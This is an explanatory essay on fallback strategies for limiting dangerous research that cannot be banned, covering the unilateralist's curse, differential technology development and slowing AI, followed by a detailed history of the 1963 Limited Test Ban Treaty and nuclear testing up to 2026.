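# Reducing the risk of dangerous research that cannot be banned

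## When a ban is out of reach and what can be tried instead

Some scientific research carries a risk of catastrophe, meaning death or damage far beyond the people who do the work. Nuclear weapons design is the oldest modern example, and newer ones are experiments that make viruses more dangerous and the building of very capable AI systems. The direct way to remove such a risk is a ban, which here means an enforced legal prohibition that binds everyone able to do the research. Few prohibitions meet that standard, because a national law binds only the people in one country, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and either can go unenforced.

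When dangerous research cannot be banned, people can still try to reduce the risk through fallback strategies. They can make the work more expensive, pay the researchers to do something else, try to change minds, or press for different rules about who approves and funds experiments. None of these stops all of the work. A fallback's value depends on how much it stops, how much of that work starts again elsewhere, how long the restraint lasts and what it costs.

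### Why a ban may be unavailable

Sometimes no authority has power over everyone who might do the research. The US Congress can forbid Americans to do an experiment, but it can't forbid a laboratory in another country to do it. In other cases a rule exists, but nobody can verify that it is being followed. Most states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspectors, and a fermenter used to make vaccines can also be used to make a weapon.

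Strong demand is another obstacle to a ban. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of recreational drugs, which are still widely produced and used after decades of worldwide effort against both supply and demand. Scientific research into the drugs, however, fell drastically because scientists, unlike dealers, obeyed the law.

Disagreement about the danger can also block a ban before anyone drafts it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed work could make a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists disagree about whether the benefits of that work justify the risk, and a legislature that hears respectable experts on both sides has little reason to ban it outright.

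Which alternatives can help depends on why a ban is out of reach. Better evidence may settle a disagreement about danger, but it will not help a regulator who cannot see inside a laboratory. Timing also matters. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people rarely know that a technology concerns them when they could influence it most. For AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which events and technical changes could leave governments unable to restrain development by the time they want to.

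### The completion conjecture and the record of past bans

Much of the pessimism about bans rests on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease," people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology."

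The claim is about capabilities rather than particular machines, and about the very long run. Bostrom reasons that even if every funder neglects some capability, people will still reach it eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding will have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability remained too difficult forever, or if people could develop it but never did, even while the rest of science continued.

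Bostrom did not insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and it is weaker than it first sounds because people can have a capability and never use it, and funding decisions can bring one capability forward and leave another for later. Accepting the conjecture means giving up on permanent prevention, but a delay of thirty years is still possible and could be very valuable if defenses arrive in the meantime.

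Sandberg tested the pessimism against history, looking at attempts to control everything from margarine to blinding lasers. Some patterns emerged:

| | Bans tend to work when | Bans tend to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | it is large, expensive and visible, or the use is obvious | people can develop the technology in small, cheap, hard-to-monitor settings |
| Demand | nobody, or only a few, want the technology | there are strong incentives to get it |
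| Control | there is a single point of decision and enforcement | there are many regulators, developers or customers |

Controlling equipment has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Governments failed to keep the general principles secret, but they could restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but these failed because software crossed borders too easily.

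Sandberg found no watertight ban, but research turned out to be more sensitive to prohibition than the use of a finished technology. Unlike smugglers, researchers mostly work in the open, inside organizations that try to follow the law, and they depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. This is the main reason to think that measures well short of a ban could affect research at all.

### How one willing actor can undo the restraint of many

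In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion were possible. He decided to tell no one. Other physicists were doing similar experiments, and some plausibly kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. His disclosure set off Britain's bomb project, according to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

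The general problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Many actors can each take a step that affects everybody, and each judges independently, with some error, whether the step would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, most actors will see that and hold back, but because any one of them can act alone, the decision rests with whoever has the most optimistic estimate.

Let *p* be the chance that any one actor mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. With *N* independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and his co-authors give an example where the true value of the step is −1 and actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that somebody proceeds is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty, even though every actor in the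 model wants the common good and none is reckless.

The paper proposes that actors share what they know, discount their own optimism, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. The discount has to be large. In one version of the model, each of four actors should proceed only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in that estimate.

Real actors are less independent than the formula assumes. Scientists who read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that one of them breaks ranks. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection, that a good deal of progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that lone actors already face punishment, lost funding and the difficulty of finding a better way, so a norm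 of conformity would hold them back even more. It adds that in fields such as weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

Rotblat's case fits poorly with that last claim. The objection still has force against a general rule of conformity, because in most of life a bad initiative can fail and a good one can spread. It has less force where a single error is irreversible.

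### The main fallbacks

Indirect pressure makes an activity harder or more expensive without prohibiting it. It can work through money, permits, insurance, suppliers or reputation. For example, a 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites without outlawing the gambling itself. Some gamblers found ways around the law, but according to Sandberg, it for years kept a market aimed at Americans from growing.

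Restricting supplies can be an effective way to limit research when there are few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reports that the US government pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Governments can also influence research they pay for, and the 2026 US policy on dangerous virus research relies on this.

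Some of the pressure to limit dangerous research comes from people who do not share the strategist's fear of catastrophe but object to another harm, such as pollution or cost. Anger about radioactive fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty that confined its members' nuclear tests to underground sites, and in 2026 American voters backed limits on AI data centers over utility bills and water. Such limits can pass without agreement about the catastrophe, but they are designed to address the other harm. If engineers eliminate the pollution, the reason for the limit disappears even though the danger remains.

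Redirection moves researchers, money or curiosity from dangerous work to safer work. It avoids arguing about whether the original work was wrong, and it suits academic science, where research follows funding "perhaps too readily," as Sandberg puts it. But someone has to keep paying for as long as the dangerous work would otherwise be the more attractive job.

A campaign to change opinion can aim at the general public or at elite consensus, which is broad agreement among the scientists, funders, executives and officials who decide whether the work goes ahead. Opinion affects demand for a technology. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries banned human cloning, and Sandberg attributes the apparent success of those laws simply to very low demand.

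Institutional reform changes who reviews, permits or pays for research, and by what rules. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen manuscripts for material especially open to misuse, after two published studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons. The procedure had no legal force, but it left scientists with fewer places to publish hazardous results, which directly addresses the unilateralist's curse. Reform often begins with a moratorium, a voluntary or legally required pause in research that gives people time to write the rules.

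### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002. It fits the completion conjecture well, because even if every important capability eventually arrives, people can still choose the order.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks that American engineers fitted to nuclear weapons from the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is and reduces the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal power.

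The US military, however, resented the locks, fitted them slowly and, by one account that Sandberg cites, may have set the codes to all zeros. Safety features often do little when they are added after an organization has formed its habits.

Solar power is an encouraging example. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting level, so governments that bought panels before they were competitive helped make them cheap. Early funding has a large effect on protective technologies with a similar learning curve, though not all have one.

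Acceleration also has a political advantage. People generally like new technology and research funding, so trying to take these away is likely to meet more resistance than trying to add something useful, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out. The unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage, because a protective project needs only one willing funder, however many others misjudge it.

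It is hard to decide what counts as protective. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It looks purely defensive, but many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper favored developing superintelligence early to protect against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and takes the change as a sign that the classification depends partly on what people are worried about at the time.

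Sandberg replies that some cases are much easier to foresee than others. Foresight is most reliable when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, as with an experiment meant to make a virus spread more easily. Prediction is also easier when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. This excludes many general-purpose technologies, where one advance can serve both attack and defense.

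### Slowing a technology without prohibiting it

In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of partial measures. People benefit from front-door locks even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar.

Nielsen's main example is nuclear power. Its opponents plausibly stopped, or long delayed, certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them so expensive to develop that nobody pursued them, though they did not stop the industry as a whole. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, likewise describes countries where accumulated regulation has made new plants prohibitively expensive.

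A defender of Bostrom could answer that a technology with ruinous costs has no large commercial potential, so Bostrom's claim still holds. Nielsen accepts that the example is then not a counterexample to the claim as worded. But if public hostility can remove a technology's commercial potential, that potential was never fixed. Indirect pressure depends on opponents being able to reduce it.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues more broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people commonly hold back from developing valuable technologies. She lists several that were slowed out of caution or ethical concern, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population) and many kinds of medical research. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people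 a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The economic incentive to develop a technology can also be weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace's methods for slowing AI are similarly undramatic. Researchers can decline to do the work and persuade colleagues to do the same. Funders can move money toward understanding existing systems. Laboratories can agree in advance on conditions for pausing, governments can limit the supply of computing power, and journals can change what they publish. Grace also objects to the habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite, which leads people to dismiss a rule as worthless because it misses some projects, or a delay because it cannot last forever.

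Grace uses a simple game to argue that competition does not always defeat restraint, contrary to the usual view that whoever holds back loses to a rival who does not. Two players each have ten units and decide whether to build something. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Now suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. Building alone has an expected payoff of −1, while both players get 0 if neither builds. Each player now does best by copying the other.

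With the same payoffs, the temptation to build alone disappears once the chance of disaster passes 45%. Grace says the numbers are invented, but in real cases too, the outcome depends on how dangerous the players believe the technology is. A player who puts the risk at 5% will race, and no theory of coordination will help until that belief changes. This is a strong reason to consider trying to change opinions about the risk.

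Grace was arguing with people who feared AI but dismissed the idea of slowing it. By 2026 the idea had become much more respectable in those circles. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats "capability restraint" as one of three basic factors in developing advanced AI safely.

Societies can also slow the wrong things. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, written in support of a ban on advanced AI research, lists American controls on drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing, and calls many of them excessive. It argues that US drug regulation kills more people through delay than it saves. If that is right, the evidence that ordinary friction works also shows how much harm it can do.

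### Were the abandoned technologies any good?

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is the widest collection of cases. It surveys technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust." Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

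Some projects ended because of treaties or fear of the consequences, others because of cost or a bureaucratic feud. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas suspects that even a long list understates how often people hold back, because weapons that nobody built leave little or no record in the archives, while new weapons are hard to miss.

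One objection is that engineers may have abandoned many of these technologies because they would not work or would cost too much. If so, their abandonment isn't evidence of whether people will give up something they badly want. A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised this objection about atomic gardening, in which breeders irradiate seeds in the hope of useful mutations. The reader denied that public nervousness had held it back. Most Texas grapefruit and California rice come from varieties bred this way, but it never became the dominant method because it is laborious. A breeder might plant a million mutated seeds and find nothing.

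The same doubt applies to some of the bans Sandberg counts as successful. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification, but it may have had little to prevent. The cloud seeding tried in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and no one has since made weather control militarily useful.

Maas concedes that in some cases the people in charge judged the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant. In a few others, they seem to have stopped because of treaty commitments, international standing, public pressure or real concern about risk, and Maas warns against assuming after the fact that an abandoned project was never viable. That is fair, but "a few" is far fewer than the length of the list suggests. Some of the cases also look more like delay than abandonment. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think,"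 and other people reached that goal by another route, much as the completion conjecture predicts.

A stricter test helps. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. By October 2023 AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases:

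- Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, with a forgone value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, where the estimated loss for COVID-19 alone was $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

These ranges are very rough, and the other entries on the list, such as airships and fracking, were plausible candidates that nobody had yet checked. Three good cases are enough to refute the claim that people never resist a valuable technology, but far too few to show how often they do. Maas does not expect the record to apply easily to AI, which lacks several features that made earlier restraint possible, such as a long delay before any profitable use or control by a single institution.

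### A yardstick for work that moves

When a measure works, the people it stops may start again in another place, organization or form, which is called displacement. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private donors kept paying, several states provided their own funding to keep scientists from leaving the country, and the field carried on in the United States and abroad. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* considers the fear that limits on AI would push research to places with looser rules, and finds that such fears have not come true with other technologies. The embryo case suggests that this finding is too sweeping. Each case needs its own assessment of how much work would move and how dangerous it would be in its new setting.

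A simple formula shows why both matter. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let *c* be the share of the dangerous activity that a measure stops. This can be no larger than its coverage, the share that the measure reaches. Let *d* be the share of the stopped work that reappears elsewhere, and *r* the danger of the reappearing work relative to the original. If the risk before was 1, the untouched work contributes 1 − *c* and the displaced work contributes *c* × *d* × *r*. Adding the two gives:

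risk after ÷ risk before = 1 − *c*(1 − *d*·*r*)

Take a measure that stops 60% of the work:

| Share stopped (*c*) | Share that reappears (*d*) | Relative danger (*r*) | Risk after ÷ risk before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |

If a quarter of the stopped work moves and is no more dangerous than before, the risk falls by 45%. If half of it moves and becomes twice as dangerous, the risk stays the same. If that half becomes three times as dangerous, the risk rises by 30%. Whether a measure helps or harms depends on whether *d* × *r*, the share that moves times its relative danger, is below or above 1. Stopping a larger share of the work makes the benefit or harm larger.

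Work that moves into a secret program, or to a laboratory with less experience and weaker safety rules, may well become more dangerous, but work that loses its best equipment and most of its staff may become less dangerous because it is slower and less capable. In most real cases nobody has measured the relative danger, *r*, and estimates of *d* are not much better.

The yardstick compares two moments, so it leaves out how long the restraint lasts and its downsides. It also assumes that risk rises in proportion to the amount of work. This is reasonable when each project adds a small chance of disaster, but it overstates the benefit of restraint when a single success anywhere is enough to cause one. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, twenty actors each have a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. If the restraint stops twelve of them with no displacement, the formula gives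 a ratio of 0.4, but the chance that somebody goes ahead falls only from 97% to 75%, a ratio of 0.77.

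## Nuclear weapons tests: restricted because of fallout

A nuclear test is an experiment in which weapons designers explode a device to learn whether it works and how it affects its surroundings. At least eight countries have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945, according to *The Nuclear Testing Tally* from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Stopping the tests appealed to people who feared nuclear war, because without tests it is hard for a country to improve its bombs or to trust its first one.

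From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. In 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allows them underground. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris, or fallout, across continents, while rock traps most of the debris from an underground one. The treaty addressed fallout, but the three countries continued to develop weapons through underground tests for another three decades.

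### Why negotiators could not agree on a full ban

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of tests and announced that it would hold no more. This put pressure on US President Dwight Eisenhower to stop as well, but first he wanted to know whether anyone could detect secret tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and compared four ways of detecting an explosion: air samples, sound waves, tremors in the ground and electromagnetic signals. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

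The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor warranted an inspection. Still, the report was encouraging enough for Eisenhower to offer a one-year moratorium, and talks on a permanent ban opened on October 31. All three countries rushed through a last batch of tests beforehand, which helped bring the total for 1958 to 116, the most in any year until then.

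The talks soon ran into a problem because a small underground explosion looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. American data from late 1958 seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling them apart. But the US Air Force office that analyzed the data had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake. In the meantime, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that unless inspectors examined about 1,715 tremors a year, they had almost no chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

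Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also warned that a country could muffle a test by setting it off inside a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like a half-kiloton one. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government, pointed out that even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters. He thought the scheme was impractical but could find no error in the theory.

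Since instruments alone could not settle the matter, the Americans and British wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. In 1959 US officials had talked about 100 visits a year. The offers that followed were much lower:

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 a year | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, by November |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

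In early 1963 President John F. Kennedy privately authorized his negotiator to settle for five inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three. Burr and Montford doubt that this difference alone prevented a full ban, because the two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work.

Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he had some reason to. Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would place "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

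The Americans also disagreed about how certain they had to be of detecting cheating under a ban. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system as long as the chance of getting caught deterred cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the country ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. Conservative senators wanted something close to certainty, and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

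Many of the people who stressed the risk of cheating also wanted to go on testing. Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the Soviets could hide underground explosions, while his laboratory wanted to develop small battlefield weapons. That interest does not make his argument wrong, and decoupling was a real possibility. But Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disputed Teller's claims about concealment, and the physicist Hans Bethe assured Herter that the United States was ahead and already had weapons of "every type in every yield." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told McNamara in April 1963 that superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments."

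Khrushchev's generals wanted tests too, and he gave in first, during the crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The moratorium had lasted almost three years, but it seems to have only postponed much of the work it stopped. The two countries carried out 244 tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with 159 in 1957 and 1958.

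### How fallout became everyone's problem

Fallout made nuclear testing a public concern because it reached people at home. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 8 and contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

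Scientists worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. It resembles calcium chemically, so the body builds it into bones and teeth, where half of it is still radioactive after 29 years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium in food.

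Opposition to the tests grew quickly. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling circulated a petition for a test ban, and 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. In November 1961 about 100,000 women in 110 American communities left their homes and jobs for a day to demand a ban.

The most famous evidence came from the baby teeth of children in St. Louis. In *Incisors in the heartland*, Mangano (2011) traces the idea to the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who proposed in August 1958 that scientists collect baby teeth around the world. Teeth take up strontium as they form, so a laboratory can use a shed tooth to estimate how much a child absorbed early in life. Months later, a citizens' committee in St. Louis began such a survey with scientists from Washington University. Volunteers handed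 out forms through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, and parents filled in details about the child. The university's dental school measured the strontium, and by 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

The results suggested that an average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. Studies in other countries found similar rises, followed by sharp falls after the 1963 treaty. The fiftyfold increase alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the dose was, because large-scale testing had barely begun in 1950 and the starting level was very low. The survey measured exposure and was not designed to measure illness.

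Later research on whether fallout caused illness is less certain. A US government study tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths, while Mangano cites an estimate of 15,000. The nonprofit that Mangano directs acquired 85,000 leftover teeth and found that the teeth of donors who had died of cancer by age 50 contained more than twice as much strontium as those of healthy donors. Mangano says these results are not conclusive.

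### Did the baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

The timing of the tooth survey does not fit very well with the popular account in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* (Knox, 2025), in which such evidence roused the public and so convinced leaders to sign the treaty. Children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. Earlier results had attracted national attention by 1960, but the survey most clearly entered policymaking when the physician Eric Reiss presented its findings to the Senate in support of the treaty, which Kennedy had already agreed to.

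The declassified record also shows that American leaders had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere several times before, starting in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one again in September 1961 and August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time until he accepted in the summer of 1963. Nothing in the record connects his change of position to the Missouri study of fallout in baby teeth.

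Kennedy also wanted a treaty because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having them in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard." China worried him most. His advisers hoped a treaty would isolate the Chinese government and pressure it to stop its nuclear program. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action against that program, but Khrushchev did not take up the idea. McNamara also believed a ban would preserve America's technical lead.

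Fallout does appear in the diplomatic record, mostly as a concern about world opinion. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States." In 1962 Kennedy worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. Khrushchev thought a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space would satisfy world opinion. The survey's absence from these secret papers does not prove that it had no influence, because papers about diplomacy are unlikely to show the influence of a local health campaign. Most likely, the survey was one of many things that made open-air testing unpopular, and it did more to help the treaty through the Senate than to persuade Kennedy to seek it.

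The limited treaty also avoided the argument over inspectors, because countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside Soviet territory. The tests that frightened the public were therefore also the easiest to police. If fallout had come mainly from underground tests, public demands to stop them would have raised the same dispute that blocked the full ban.

### What the military asked for in return

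The treaty still needed the support of the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have sunk it in the Senate. In August 1963 they agreed to it on four conditions:

- an "aggressive" program of underground tests;
- continued support for the weapons laboratories, so that they could keep making progress;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere if national security required it;
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities.

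Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser, later called this a "high price." To meet the readiness condition, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion, but never used them for an atmospheric test. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty stopped

The three governments kept their promise. The table below uses the Arms Control Association's figures, and its "atmosphere" row includes the small number of tests under water and in space.

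| Tests | Through 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet and British, in the atmosphere | 455 | 0 |
| US, Soviet and British, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| All other countries, of any kind | 9 | 257 |

The treaty was a large success in limiting fallout. France and China refused to sign it and exploded about 70 more bombs in the atmosphere, but both eventually stopped. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice and sent naval ships to the test area, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980, and no government has announced an atmospheric test since.

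The treaty affected weapons development much less. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1964 to 1992, almost exactly its rate from 1951 to 1958. In terms of the earlier formula for displaced work, nearly all the testing that the treaty stopped moved underground, where it was about as useful to weapons designers. Underground tests cost more, and they were unsuitable for giant bombs like the one of more than 50 megatons that the Soviet Union had exploded in 1961. The Joint Chiefs had also thought they needed tests in every environment, so the treaty presumably held weapons development back somewhat. But the United States still used underground tests in the 1970s to develop the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation.

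Because the treaty was adopted to reduce fallout, countries could keep testing underground, which removed most of the fallout but left the danger of nuclear war unchanged. Restrictions adopted for a reason other than the main danger usually have this weakness. Today's limits on AI data centers could fail to reduce the danger from AI in the same way if builders find a way to spare local power and water supplies.

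### Relief or first step?

The partial treaty may also have made a full ban harder to get. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Most people no longer had to worry about strontium in their children's milk, and the armed services had been promised more tests. Diplomats did not finish a treaty banning all tests for another 33 years. President Jimmy Carter made substantial progress toward one in the late 1970s, but the Pentagon, the Energy Department and members of Congress opposed it, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the effort.

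Others see the 1963 treaty as a first step. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, stresses that the pressure to end all tests continued after 1963. US arms control officials had predicted that a test ban would do little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but would make further agreements more likely. The 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty committed its members to keep negotiating toward an end to all tests. Detection also improved, partly because the Joint Chiefs had insisted on it. Starting in 1976, an international group of scientists spent 20 years designing the seismic network that a full ban would need.

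Khrushchev had withdrawn all his concessions on inspections before he accepted the partial treaty, so the treaty did not prevent a full ban in 1963. If it made a full ban less likely, it did so later. Public protest did not disappear after the treaty. In June 1982, about 750,000 people gathered in New York to protest against the arms race as a whole, of which tests were only one part.

The way testing ended is some evidence that the partial treaty weakened support for a full ban. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement against the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where people were furious about the damage to their health and land. That year the Soviet government had to cancel 11 of 18 planned tests, and the site closed in 1991. People near the site still had the grievance that the rest of the world had mostly lost in 1963, and they got the site closed after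 decades of diplomacy had failed to end testing. But the Cold War was also ending, which weakened the military case for tests. The partial treaty probably delayed a full ban, though nobody can say by how much. Without it, the superpowers might well have kept testing in the open air while they argued.

### Simulations in place of explosions

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. The US Congress passed a law in 1992 that halted American tests for nine months and required negotiations on a global ban. President Bill Clinton extended the halt. In September 1996, the UN General Assembly voted 158 to 3 to adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

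The treaty has never taken effect. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents thought other countries would cheat.

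Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests in three decades, and only North Korea has tested in this century. The American laboratories could accept not testing partly because a program called stockpile stewardship gave them other ways to study their weapons. They run computer simulations, conduct experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and examine aging warheads for defects. Every year the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command certify that each type of weapon is safe and reliable.

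Stewardship answers the objection that weapons will decay unless someone tests them. Frank Rose, a former deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, said in Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* that "we actually understand more about how weapons work now" than at the height of testing. That knowledge makes it easier to do without explosions, but the laboratories did not give up weapons research. Unlike the programs that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, stewardship kept the same experts working on the same weapons without explosive tests.

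### Testing in 2026

The moratorium is now under more strain than at any time since 1996. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that explosions were planned, and the United States had carried out none by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In March 2026 a State Department official told the Senate that the government had made no decision about a testing program, but did not rule out underground explosions, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

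The American case rests on the old problem of small underground explosions. US officials say China carried out one in June 2020, which China denies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no convincing evidence of it, and the organization that monitors the 1996 treaty said it had detected nothing consistent with a test, according to the Slovene report *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026). On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, which had worried Eisenhower's advisers in 1959. US officials believe China used decoupling, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*.

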